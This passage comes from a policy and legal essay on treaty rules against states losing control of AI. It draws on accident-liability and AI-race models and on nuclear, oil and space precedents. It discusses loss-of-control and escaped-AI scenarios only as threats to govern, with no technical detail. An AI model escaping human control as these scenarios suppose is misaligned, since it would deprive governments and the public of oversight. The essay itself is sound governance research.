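Suppose the government in the example thinks an accident is a tenth as likely as it really is. It believes the chance of an accident is 1 percent with low care, instead of 10 percent, and 0.2 percent with high care. It then picks low care even with a penalty of 150, as the last row of the table shows. A government that bore all the harm itself would make the same mistake.

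This is a familiar weakness of liability. *Topics in the Economics of Tort Liability*, a textbook chapter, notes that people who can't calculate the chance of an accident accurately may cause too many accidents or too severe ones. Someone who overestimates the risk may instead take far too much precaution.

An estimate of the risk of losing control of AI could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because there are no past cases to count. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026). A minister whose advisers said 1 percent would think the risk was less than a tenth as large, and would worry less. Neither figure is based on accident statistics like those a car insurer has, and Hubinger's may be the one that is wrong.

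A large enough penalty could, in theory, make up for the error. The government in the example would take high care only if the penalty were more than about 1,617, or eight times the total harm. No state is likely to agree to such a penalty, particularly one that thinks the danger is remote.

A rule that names the precautions, and punishes a government for skipping them whether or not anything goes wrong, works much better here. The government thinks that low care has an expected cost of 0.5 and high care 8.1, so a penalty of just over 7.6 is enough to make it comply if every violation is punished. If inspectors caught only half of the violations, the penalty would have to be twice as large, which is still only about 1% of 1,617. The government will comply even if it thinks an accident is unlikely, as long as it thinks inspectors are likely to catch violations.

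This is the strongest argument in the model for clause B or D over clause A. But whoever writes the list must understand the risk better than the government does, and governments write treaty lists. If most of them underestimated the risk, they would agree on precautions that were too weak. A government that underestimates the risk also sees little reason to sign, so the rule may not bind the states that need it most.

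Weil suggests instead that the law require companies to carry liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous systems. A company whose leaders thought the risk was negligible would still need to persuade an insurer to cover it before it could train or deploy a system. It is hard to see who could insure a great power in this way.

A charge for near misses would probably fail at first too, because a government that expected few accidents would also expect few near misses. But the government might learn faster. If it took little care, near misses would happen about half the time rather than the 5 percent it had expected, and after a few it would have difficulty defending its old estimate.

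### When care costs a lead

A government may understand the risk and still think that being careful would put it at too great a disadvantage. On 8 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, rejected a pause in AI development: "We can’t pause. You can’t, because the Chinese won’t pause." Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes the remark while arguing for talks on slowing down. Bessent's point was that American caution would let China get ahead, and he didn't deny that AI was dangerous.

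Suppose, in the example, that medium care costs the government a further 8 in lost lead and high care a further 15. Even with the 150 penalty, low care now has the lowest expected cost, at 20, compared with 21 for medium care and 27 for high care. A government that bore all the harm itself, with no penalty, would make the same choice. Rivalry therefore weakens the objection where it seemed strongest, in the case of a well-informed government with everything to lose.

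Yet a country's rival gains roughly as much position as the country loses, so high care is still best for the two together. If both took the same precautions, neither would fall behind. A treaty could bring this about, but each side would need to see that the other was complying. Clause B or D would give them something to inspect, which clause A does not.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much a race to build the first powerful AI can reduce safety. Each of several competing teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with a probability equal to the level of safety the team chose, and otherwise causes a disaster.

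A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

In the version where no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning if all choose the same level of safety. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/μ, and each extra win is worth its level of safety times e. But it also makes a disaster more likely in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when the level of safety is μ/(en). If every team chooses that level, or 1 if μ/(en) is above 1, no team gains by changing its level alone.

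With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, each team picks a safety level of one half, so the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, both choose complete safety and the risk disappears. Disasters happen in the model because each team would rather risk one than lose the race, even though no team wants a disaster or would gain from one.

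Some of Bessent's language suggests an enmity close to 1. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that if China pulled away "then nothing else would matter". If he meant this literally, he thought a Chinese lead would be as bad as the worst things AI could do.

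In the model, knowing more about capabilities can also make the race more dangerous. With two teams, full enmity and μ equal to 1, the chance of disaster is one half if neither team knows any capabilities, and two thirds if each team knows only its own or if both are public. A team that knows it is weak may take less care over safety to catch up, and a leader may do the same when it sees a rival close behind. At lower enmity, publishing everyone's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own, but keeping them all ignorant is never more dangerous than either.

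Treaty drafters should be careful with this result because it concerns knowledge of a rival's capabilities, and inspectors checking a rival's precautions could reveal much less about those. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest that building trust, merging projects and making agreements could help teams avoid the race's worst outcomes.

The model has only one finish line, but the United States and China may have different goals. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations describes the American approach as a huge bet on artificial general intelligence, and the Chinese one as a plan to spread AI quickly through industry. The host of a Brookings discussion, *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*, observes that the Trump administration often uses the idea of a race to explain why it limits regulation of AI companies. Bessent's remark may therefore be partly a justification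 for a policy the administration already wanted. But a mistaken belief that there is a race can reduce care as much as a real race can.

As the Center for American Progress notes, Bessent's argument assumed that China would not cooperate, so Chinese cooperation might change it. The signs since then have been mixed. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in mid-September that China's foreign ministry had pushed back against American AI companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". Later that month, when Trump and Xi agreed on an incident alert system, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such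 an exchange could make precautions easier for both countries, but it wouldn't commit either to taking them.

### Penalties without a court

Economists built the accident model for people whom a court can order to pay. No court can fine a state and collect the money. For a state, F is whatever other states choose to do, such as restricting trade or shutting its companies out of their markets. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book goes much further, proposing that a coalition of powers be ready to use military force against a country that insists on building superintelligence, and citing the American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025 as a precedent.

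These sanctions also hurt the states that impose them, so a government may doubt that the others will impose them. The threat is least credible against the United States and China, so the model's F may be smallest for the states whose care matters most.

Within a state, different people make the decisions and bear the costs. Companies take most of the precautions and pay for them, ministers decide how strict to be, and taxpayers would bear much of the burden of any sanctions. A minister who expects to leave office in two years may care little about a penalty that could arrive in ten. The threat of a penalty improves safety only if the government turns it into rules or charges for its own developers. It can enforce these through its domestic courts.

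If states can impose only small penalties on each other, what triggers those penalties matters a great deal. Even if the government in the example judges the risk correctly, it will take high care only if the penalty for an accident is more than 117. If it is certain to be penalized for taking anything less than high care, a penalty just over 4 is enough, and the other states can impose it while the problem can still be corrected.

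## What earlier rules on unintended nuclear and oil releases achieved

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed a treaty that included an outcome ban, probably the closest precedent for clause A. But both superpowers' nuclear tests later leaked radioactive material across borders. A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents relied on precautions and reporting, much like clauses B and C. Rules on oil from tankers have included both a limit on discharges and a requirement for equipment.

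### A ban on leaks that nobody wanted

The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, came out of public alarm about fallout, the radioactive dust that nuclear explosions scatter. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll exploded with almost twice the expected force, and its fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*, governments spent the eight years before the treaty trying to agree on a test ban, but could not settle how to check for secret underground explosions. In July 1963 the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union set that problem aside and negotiated a narrower treaty within ten days.

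The treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It also prohibits an explosion anywhere else, which in practice means underground, if it "causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible. Unlike the first prohibition, which covers an act, the second covers an outcome, because a government chooses where to set off a bomb but not whether an underground test will leak.

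The people running the tests had their own reasons to avoid leaks. In the 1960s they recorded most of their data on film in trailers near the explosion, and leaked radiation turned the film black. The Defense Nuclear Agency's *Caging the Dragon* (1995) collects interviews with American scientists and engineers who worked on containing the radioactive material underground. One of them, Cliff Olsen of the Livermore weapons laboratory, thought about ninety percent of the effort in those days went into protecting data, and the rest was a response to pressure from Washington. He was recalling events from decades earlier, but his colleague Billy Hudson gave much the same account. Premise 1 of the objection, that everyone involved already wants to avoid the accident, was therefore largely true of underground testing.

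It was not clear what counted as a breach. James Carothers, who conducted the interviews and chaired the American review panel from 1971, points out that "debris" could mean any radioactive product of the explosion or only the particles that settle on the ground. On the narrower reading, a test could send any amount of radioactive xenon or krypton abroad without a breach, because these gases disperse in the air instead of settling. *The Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Adushkin and Leith, 2001) translates the word in the Russian text as "fallout", which seems to favour the narrower reading. But it also describes a broader rule, under which radioactivity in the air leaving a country could not exceed normal global levels. Two governments could easily disagree in the same way over what "control" means in clause A.

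The treaty also did not provide for inspectors. According to NTI's *Partial Test Ban Treaty (PTBT)*, each party could check on the others only with its own technical means. Carothers adds that if nobody detected radioactive material abroad, it was difficult or impossible to claim a violation.

### Leaks on both sides

An American underground nuclear test called Pike leaked badly on 13 March 1964, five months after the treaty took effect. Its yield was more than one and a half times the highest its designers had thought credible. The explosion was only about 400 feet down, under a long pipe that had no closures and ended in a layer of free-flowing sand.

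Some of this was known before the test, but not to the people who needed it. Bob Bass, who was installing instruments for the test, recalled that a colleague had lowered a camera into nearby holes and found a network of tunnels. The crew tried to fill the cavern and failed. Robert Brownlee, a Los Alamos scientist responsible for part of the test, learned about the sand only after the explosion. Fallout reached Las Vegas and headed towards Mexico City, where Brownlee believed somebody had measured it. He recalled that officials in Washington knew it had crossed the border and were severe with the laboratories. The laboratories promised new procedures, including a meeting at which the bomb's designer had to vouch for the expected yield.

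Nuclear tests continued to leak radioactive material. According to a National Security Archive announcement reproduced in Det danske Fredsakademi's *Kronologi over fredssagen og international politik 2. August 2013* (2013), a test called Pin Stripe sent a radioactive cloud towards the American Midwest in April 1966. Officials temporarily took a herd of Nevada dairy cows off pasture. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, later concluded that there had been no risk to health.

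In January 1965, the Soviet Union set off a nuclear explosion to dig a reservoir under the bed of the Shagan river, at the Semipalatinsk test site in what is now Kazakhstan. The explosion left a crater 415 metres wide, and some of the fallout landed outside the Soviet Union. Adushkin and Leith cite a Russian review that counts this as the only underground test at Semipalatinsk to spread identifiable fallout abroad, although about half of the tests there released some radioactive gas.

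The record was worse at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic. One test in October 1966 released about 10 million curies of radioactivity, and another in October 1970 released about 2 million. These figures cover everything that escaped into the air, some or all of which may have stayed within Soviet territory.

Neither superpower drew much public attention to the other's leaks. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) reports that State Department officials identified "technical violations" by the Soviet Union, but a department document describes a tacit "gentleman's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". The two governments wanted to keep the issue out of politics and avoid public criticism of nuclear testing in general, which worried Washington more than Moscow. Both also had leaks, so either could have answered an accusation with one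 of its own.

In the care model's terms, the penalty from other states was close to zero, so the clause was a weak threat even though it was legally binding and both sides knew of breaches. If AI developers in two rival countries both had embarrassing failures, the two governments might easily reach a similar understanding about clause A.

### Baneberry and the reviews that followed

On 18 December 1970, radioactive dust from an American underground nuclear test called Baneberry broke through the surface about three minutes after the explosion. It poured out of a 315-foot crack and rose at least 8,000 feet. Wind near the ground carried some of it over a workers' camp that nobody had evacuated, because forecasters had expected the wind to blow the other way. According to the National Security Archive, 86 workers were exposed to radiation and had to be decontaminated, and Canadian authorities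 detected particles on their side of the border.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* (1989), a review for the US Congress, puts the release at 6.7 million curies, or about 6 percent of the radioactivity the explosion produced. Its chapter *Containing Underground Nuclear Explosions* makes a weaker claim about Canada, stating only that the material reached the border. The exact cause remains uncertain, but the leading explanation is a combination of wet clay too weak to hold the pressure, buried rock that reflected the blast, and a nearby fault through which gas could escape.

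The Atomic Energy Commission stopped testing for seven months to examine its procedures, then reorganized its review panel, which had treated leaks as fairly routine. The old panel had a category for tests that its members expected to release a significant amount of radioactive material, and Olsen recalled "no particular onus" in receiving it. The testers just notified different people beforehand. Even the safest category, as officials defined it in 1966, came with a warning that unforeseen conditions might lead to detectable radioactivity at the border, so the government was knowingly accepting the risk of a breach.

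The new Containment Evaluation Panel first met in March 1971. It had more experts on rock and groundwater, and its guidelines required members to ignore the cost, schedule and purpose of a test. Each member rated their confidence in the plan for containing the explosion as high, adequate or doubtful. The panel could only advise, but as of 1989 officials had never requested permission for a test that any member had rated doubtful.

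As a precaution, engineers buried each device at a depth in feet of roughly 400 times the cube root of its yield in kilotons, and never less than 600 feet. They based this depth on the highest yield the device could credibly produce, which might be much higher than the yield they expected. They filled the shaft with gravel, sand and solid plugs, and sealed the cables so that gas could not travel up them. For most tests in tunnels, they built three containment vessels, one inside another, and designed each to hold the explosion if the others failed.

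The office's figures suggest a large improvement:

| American tests | Radioactive release (curies) |
|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests in Nevada, 1951–63 | 12,000,000,000 |
| Three underground tests in 1962 (Platte, Eel and Des Moines) | 14,800,000 |
| 26 other underground tests, 1958–70 | 3,800,000 |
| Baneberry, 1970 | 6,700,000 |
| All releases from underground tests, 1971–88 | 54,000 |

A person who stood at the most exposed point on the edge of the Nevada Test Site for every test after Baneberry would have received about as much extra radiation as people get from natural sources in 32 minutes.

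Careful review did not prevent every accident. Four of the more than 200 tests after Baneberry had containment failures, and instruments detected radioactivity outside the test site after two of them. One was Riola, in 1980. All eight panel members who rated it had expressed high confidence in its containment, and the testers had already moved it because the panel rejected the original site. The other was Diagonal Line, in November 1971. The panel had thought a slow seep of gas very likely but had not expected instruments outside the site to detect it. Officials went ahead because they judged the test worth the risk.

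The panel's definition of failure also left out some serious accidents. In 1984 the ground above the Midas Myth test collapsed and injured several people, one of whom later died. No radioactive material escaped, so the test counted as a containment success. In 1986 radioactive material from the Mighty Oak test broke through two of the three vessels and destroyed equipment worth $32 million. Operators later deliberately released 36,000 curies, two thirds of the total for 1971–88, to clear the tunnel. This did not count as a failure either. A definition of loss of control could have similar gaps if it covered only the final outcome.

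### How much of the care came from the treaty

American engineers were trying to contain nuclear explosions before any treaty required it. They first succeeded in September 1957, with a test called Rainier, after public concern about fallout had grown. By late 1961 the United States was conducting nearly all its Nevada tests underground, though it still tested in the air over the Pacific.

The treaty had its clearest effect by banning an act, nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. A one-kiloton explosion above ground releases about 10 million curies, more than the far larger underground Baneberry explosion did. The National Security Archive calls the treaty a significant success for public health because it ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, but also notes that it made underground tests routine, which helped the superpowers develop new weapons.

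The ban on debris abroad probably had some effect too. Three tests in 1962 released 14.8 million curies. In the seven years between the treaty's signature and Baneberry, underground tests released at most 3.8 million. The Office of Technology Assessment connects the improvement with the treaty, and Brownlee's account of Pike suggests that debris crossing a border got Washington's attention. But the laboratories were also gaining experience and trying to save their film. After an expensive test in 1968 lost much of its data to radiation, Livermore set up a separate containment group. Hudson, who joined it, thought its main purpose was to protect data rather than the environment.

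The clause required less of the United States because the Nevada Test Site is far from any border. Hudson thought that a few hundred feet of earth over the bomb would almost always stop radiation from getting that far. A leak could ruin an experiment or contaminate a camp without violating the treaty. The new panel's standard was much stricter, allowing no radioactivity that normal instruments could detect outside the test site and no unexpected release within it. A government that cared only about the treaty would hardly have needed such a standard, although containing a leak near its source also reliably keeps it from crossing a border.

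A comparison with the Soviet Union suggests the same thing. Both countries were bound by the same clause, but one Soviet test at Novaya Zemlya in October 1984 released about 1.1 million curies, twenty times as much as all American tests from 1971 to 1988. The comparison is rough because the rock at Novaya Zemlya produced more gas than the porous rock in Nevada, and the two countries may have counted releases differently. Still, the treaty alone can't explain why the American record improved so much after 1970. Baneberry seems to have mattered more, since the exposed workers and visible cloud raised alarm about safety at home as well as about compliance with the treaty.

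The Soviet record also shows how a rule about a result can lead to rules about conduct. When Soviet planners chose how deep to bury a device, they had to meet two conditions: radiation standards for workers and people living nearby, and the 1963 treaty. At first they made the depth proportional to the cube root of the yield. In 1964 and 1965, however, some explosions of about one kiloton leaked, even though they were deeper for their size than larger explosions that had held. For the mountain where they were testing, the planners therefore changed the formula to

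H = 70q^(1/3.4)

where H is the depth in metres and q is the yield in kilotons. A one-kiloton device had to be 70 metres down and a 100-kiloton device about 271 metres. A commission of about 25 experts also reviewed each test and could require changes to the design.

None of this was in the treaty. Each government worked out its own precautions, as it would have to under clause A, and both learned much of what they needed to know from leaks. They could learn this way because a leak was usually limited and testing could resume afterwards. Governments might also learn about AI from small failures, but they could not learn much from an irreversible loss of control.

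### An allowance for slight breaches

The superpowers handled unintended breaches more openly in their next testing treaty, the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons. Since designers can't predict a yield exactly, a government could aim below the limit and still exceed it. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* describes an understanding, included with the documents sent to the US Senate, that allowed for one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year.

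Tolerating occasional breaches of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit spared the United States and the Soviet Union from having to treat a miscalculation as cheating. It also gave them less reason to leave a safety margin, but this mattered little for nuclear tests, because an explosion of 155 kilotons is hardly more dangerous than one of 150. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both said they would respect the limit in the meantime.

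An AI treaty could include a similar allowance for failures that developers quickly corrected, such as a system that shut down only on the second attempt, but excusing one or two irreversible losses of control a year would make no sense. The parties would also need to agree on which failures were slight and which were unintentional, and software failures are harder to measure than the size of an explosion.

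### The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*, often called the Accidents Measures Agreement. It came out of a working group at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks and dealt with the risk of a nuclear war that neither side meant to start and both had an overwhelming interest in avoiding. The U.S. Department of State has published the text.

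The agreement commits each country to maintain and improve its safeguards against the accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, but it does not forbid accidental use or accidental war. Under Article 1, each country has to act only "as it deems necessary", which makes this a version of clause B in which each party writes its own list. A government that considered its safeguards adequate could comply by leaving them as they were. If the other government thought them dangerously weak, it could ask for consultations under Article 7, but these took place only "as mutually agreed".

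Article 1 looks very shallow by the standard of Downs and colleagues, because there is little sign that it changed either country's safeguards. The State Department's account of the agreement mentions no improvement that either country made because of it. The United States had decided in 1962, nine years before the agreement, to put locks on its nuclear weapons in Europe. Article 1 may still have helped an official argue for money or attention, but this would be hard to trace, since the agreement did not require the countries to describe their safeguards to each other and both kept many of the details secret.

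The duties to communicate were more definite:

- Under Article 2, each country must immediately notify the other of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The country whose weapon is involved must try at once to make it harmless or destroy it.
- Under Article 3, each must report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems, or signs of interference with those systems, if they could create a risk of war.
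- Under Article 4, each must give advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the direction of the other country.

Article 6 makes the hotline between Washington and Moscow the main channel for urgent messages.

Article 4 is the easiest to check because it covers planned launches, which the other country has a good chance of seeing. A launch without notice would be an obvious breach. Article 3 leaves much more to the judgment of the reporting country, whose officials decide whether an event could have created a risk of war. The other country may never learn of an event they decide not to report.

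These duties could reduce the harm from an accident even if neither country took more care to prevent one. A government that promptly receives an explanation for a stray missile is less likely to retaliate. The incident channel that the United States and China agreed on for AI in September 2026 could help in a similar way. But a warning helps only if the recipient can act on it, and a message that nobody can regain control of a system might arrive too late.

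The superpowers' choices in 1963 and 1971 suggest that governments will accept a ban on an outcome more readily when a breach would be survivable and other countries have some chance of detecting it. For accidental nuclear war, after which punishment would be nearly meaningless, the superpowers instead accepted duties in 1971 to take care and to communicate. But the duty to take care was so weak that the agreement is poor evidence for or against stricter precautions.

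### Two ways to stop tankers discharging oil

Oil pollution allows a more direct comparison between types of rule. After unloading, oil tankers used to fill some of their cargo tanks with seawater as ballast, and crews also washed the tanks with water. They then deliberately pumped the oily water into the sea because it was cheap, so the case provides little evidence about whether a rule can prevent accidents. But governments tried to reduce this pollution in two ways, which the political scientist Ronald Mitchell compared in *Regime Design Matters* (1994).

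The older approach limited how much oil a ship could discharge. A 1954 convention limited the oil content of discharges near coasts to 100 parts per million. Amendments agreed in 1969 limited tankers to 60 litres of oil per mile and a total of 1/15,000 of their cargo capacity on each ballast voyage. Captains could choose how to stay within these limits.

Agreements from 1973 and 1978 took a newer approach and specified equipment. Large new crude oil tankers needed separate ballast tanks, to keep seawater from mixing with oil, and a system for washing the cargo tanks with crude oil instead of water. Owners of older ships could generally choose between methods.

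Tankers complied with equipment rules far more than with discharge limits. Mitchell cites oil industry figures from the 1970s showing that tankers owned by oil companies discharged on average about three times the legal limit, while those owned by independents, who had most of the fleet, discharged about thirty times the limit. By the early 1990s, well over 90 percent of tankers had the equipment that the newer rules required.

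Separate ballast tanks were expensive and took up space that could have held cargo, so owners had a strong financial reason to avoid them. The two sets of rules also applied to largely the same countries and industry. Mitchell therefore attributes the difference mainly to how governments could monitor and enforce each rule.

To prove an illegal discharge, officials usually had to catch a ship at sea, connect it to an oil slick and show that it had released more oil than the rules allowed. Even then, prosecution was often left to the country where the ship was registered, which might have little interest in pursuing it. Missing equipment was much easier to find. An owner who wanted to leave out required equipment needed the cooperation of a shipbuilder, an insurer and the private societies that certify ships as fit to sail. If the ship still got to sea, an inspector could spot the problem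 in port and the authorities could detain the ship, which cost the owner money every day. The equipment rules thus prevented many violations that officials could only have punished afterwards under the discharge limits.

This is a strong argument for basing clause B or D on things an outsider can inspect before anything goes wrong, though it may be weaker for AI than for shipping. Engineers knew that carrying ballast water in separate tanks would reduce oily discharges, and an inspector could see whether a ship had those tanks. It is less clear which methods would keep AI under control, and harder for an inspector to check whether a developer has used them. A developer could run every test a treaty required and still lose control of a system in a way nobody had thought to test for, just as a tanker with all the required equipment could still run aground.

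## Duties to take precautions

If a properly equipped tanker runs aground and spills oil, its owner has broken a law that forbids spills but not one that only requires the equipment. International lawyers make a similar distinction for states. It determines what a government would be responsible for if it lost control of AI despite honest efforts to prevent that.

### Conduct, result and prevention

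In 1996 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted a draft on when a state is responsible for breaking an obligation. The draft sorted obligations into three kinds. An obligation of conduct requires a particular course of action, such as passing a law. An obligation of result requires an outcome and leaves the means to the state. An obligation to prevent an event, such as a mob attack on a foreign embassy, also leaves the means to the state. Under draft Article 23, a state breached this third kind only if the means it chose failed to prevent the event.

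The commission left this classification out of its final text in 2001. In practice the categories overlap. In 1985 the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a man Italy had convicted in his absence without telling him about the trial. The judges treated the right to a fair hearing as an obligation of result, but they also asked what more Italy could have done, which is a question about conduct.

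The International Law Commission's 2001 *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* retained the duty to prevent an event in Article 14(3). A state breaches such a duty when the event occurs, and the breach lasts as long as the event does. Lawyers usually take the duty to require reasonable efforts to prevent the event, not a guarantee that it will never happen.

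Clause A, under which no party shall lose control of its AI, doesn't mention effort, so a court could read it as an obligation of result or as a duty to prevent. The choice matters most to a careful government that is unlucky:

| Rule | Careless, no accident | Careless, accident | Careful, accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause A as an obligation of result | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Clause A as a duty to prevent | No breach | Breach | No breach |
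| Clause B, on stated precautions | Breach | Breach | No breach |

Only clause B covers a government that takes the risk but does not lose control. Under either reading of clause A, even openly preparing to do something reckless would normally be lawful. The International Court of Justice took this approach in 1997, in a dispute over the Danube. Czechoslovakia had spent a year building works to divert the river, but the court held that the breach came only when the water was diverted. Negotiators can also forbid attempts or preparation, as they did for genocide, but they have to do so expressly.

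### Breach without fault

A government that lost control of AI by accident could not escape responsibility just by showing that it meant no harm. Under the 2001 articles, a state is responsible if the conduct is its own and breaches an obligation. The articles do not generally require intention or carelessness, though a particular rule may, as the ban on genocide requires an intent to destroy a group. Clause A has no such requirement, so on the strict reading a state could break it without being careless.

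The main excuse would be force majeure, under Article 23 of the final text (unrelated to the old draft Article 23). It covers an irresistible force or an unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to comply. A typical example is a storm that blows a military aircraft into foreign airspace. A state can't use the excuse if its own conduct helped cause the situation or if it had accepted the risk.

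Those exceptions would probably rule out the excuse in most cases involving AI. A runaway system is beyond the state's control, but a government that funded it, or allowed its release after warnings, would have contributed to the situation. The other parties might also argue that the government accepted the risk when it signed clause A. The excuse would be stronger for a government whose own well-protected systems were compromised by an AI that had escaped from another country. Even if the excuse succeeds, the state may still owe compensation for the damage.

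### Due diligence

Due diligence is the care a state must take to prevent harm, judged by the state's conduct and not by the result alone. The International Court of Justice's *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro* (2007) is the leading judgment on how this standard applies to a duty to prevent a catastrophe. Bosnian Serb forces murdered thousands of men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The court found that Serbia had not itself committed the genocide but had broken its duty to prevent it.

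The court held that a state must use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide, but doesn't have to succeed. It is responsible if it manifestly failed to take measures within its power that might have helped. How much it must do depends on how much influence it has over the people likely to commit the crime. The duty to act begins when the state learns of a serious risk, or should normally have learned of it. A state also can't excuse itself by proving that its own efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded.

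The judges nevertheless held, relying on Article 14(3), that there is no breach unless genocide takes place. The duty is therefore structured like negligence in Gardner's account, where a person must both be careless and cause an injury. Serbia also owed no compensation, because Bosnia could not show that the killings would have stopped if Serbia had done its duty. A state harmed by another state's runaway AI would face the same difficulty. It might prove that a regulator had skipped a test but be unable to prove that the test would have caught the fault. The penalty in the care model would then be little more than a public finding of blame.

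In its advisory opinion *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), the International Court of Justice applied due diligence to a slower and less deliberate kind of harm. The court said that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and it called the diligence required for the climate "stringent". According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, *ICJ issues landmark Advisory Opinion on States’ legal obligations*, the duty includes regulating private companies. A state can't defend itself by pointing out that its emissions are a small part of the total.

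The opinion partly answers a common criticism of precaution duties, that each state would judge whether its own precautions were adequate. Under the Paris Agreement, governments choose their own climate pledges, and some had argued that they alone could decide what to pledge. The court held that their discretion was limited and that it could measure a pledge against the standard of diligence. But the court had a shared temperature goal and decades of agreed science to rely on, which judges would not have when deciding whether a government had done enough to keep AI under control.

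Judges might also never hear the case. Bosnia could sue because a clause in the Genocide Convention lets parties take disputes to the International Court of Justice. The United States and China both joined that convention with reservations against the clause, and neither accepts the court's general jurisdiction. Unless an AI treaty provided its own inspectors or judges, a strictly worded clause B could work much like the 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, under which each superpower did what it deemed necessary.

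### When a private laboratory has the accident

Companies run most of the laboratories where an accident might happen. International law treats a company's conduct as the state's only in some cases, such as when the state directed or controlled the conduct, or when the company was exercising governmental powers. A commercial AI laboratory would usually meet neither condition.

Clause A handles this badly, because "its AI" could mean the systems a government owns or every system built on its territory. The first meaning leaves out nearly all the leading developers. The second makes a government responsible for an accident at a company it may hardly supervise. That would give the government a strong incentive to supervise the company, but many governments would refuse to accept the responsibility.

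Under clause B, the government answers for its own failure to regulate. Suppose a company falsifies the results of a required containment test and then loses control of the system. The government would have a good defence if it had inspected the laboratory and checked a sample of results, but a poor one if it had simply filed the company's reports, particularly if employees had complained. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for damage to British warships from mines in its waters because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. The court did not find that Albania had laid them.

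Luo (2026) proposes that states carry out their due diligence partly by regulating the cloud companies that supply AI developers with computing power, which can identify customers, keep records and in some cases cut off access. The companies would owe no duty under international law themselves, but the state would impose requirements on them based on the severity and likelihood of the harm, what they knew, and how much control they had. Regulating them would give the government a second set of records to compare with the developer's, though this would work less well for a developer that owned its data centres.

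### Paying without having broken a rule

States have occasionally agreed to pay for accidents no matter how careful they were. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches an object into space is absolutely liable for damage the object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. For damage to another country's spacecraft, the launching state pays only if it was at fault. The stricter rule protects people who took no part in the activity, whereas another space power has accepted some of its risks.

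The convention also avoids the problem of attributing a private company's actions to a state. A launching state includes any state from whose territory or facility the object was launched, so a government can't avoid liability by blaming the firm that built the rocket.

On 24 January 1978 the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 fell out of orbit and scattered pieces of its nuclear reactor across northern Canada. The search and clean-up cost about 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed just over 6 million, relying on the convention among other grounds, and in 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million without admitting liability. Canada thus recovered about a fifth of its costs after three years, even though nobody disputed that the Soviet Union was responsible for the satellite. This modest success shows that a great power may pay something for an accident without a court forcing it to, at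 least when the amount is small.

Liability of this kind would add the financial consequence that clause A lacks. But harm from AI could be harder to trace than the debris of Cosmos 954, which Canadian searchers could pick up and identify. Copies of an AI system might run on rented computers in a dozen countries, after one company had trained it and another had modified it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) examines nuclear liability, vaccine injury schemes and financial regulation as possible models, and suggests combining strict liability with pooled compensation funds. A pool would pay victims even when nobody could trace the cause, though it would weaken each contributor's incentive to be careful. The paper acknowledges that rivalry over AI works against any such arrangement.

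Governments could impose the liability in domestic law first. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The institute argues that the public can't trust developers to take reasonable care, and compares AI development to blasting, for which courts have long imposed strict liability. But it also describes failures too large for any victim or insurer to absorb, and in those cases liability is again limited by what the defendant can pay.

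### Whether states already have the duty

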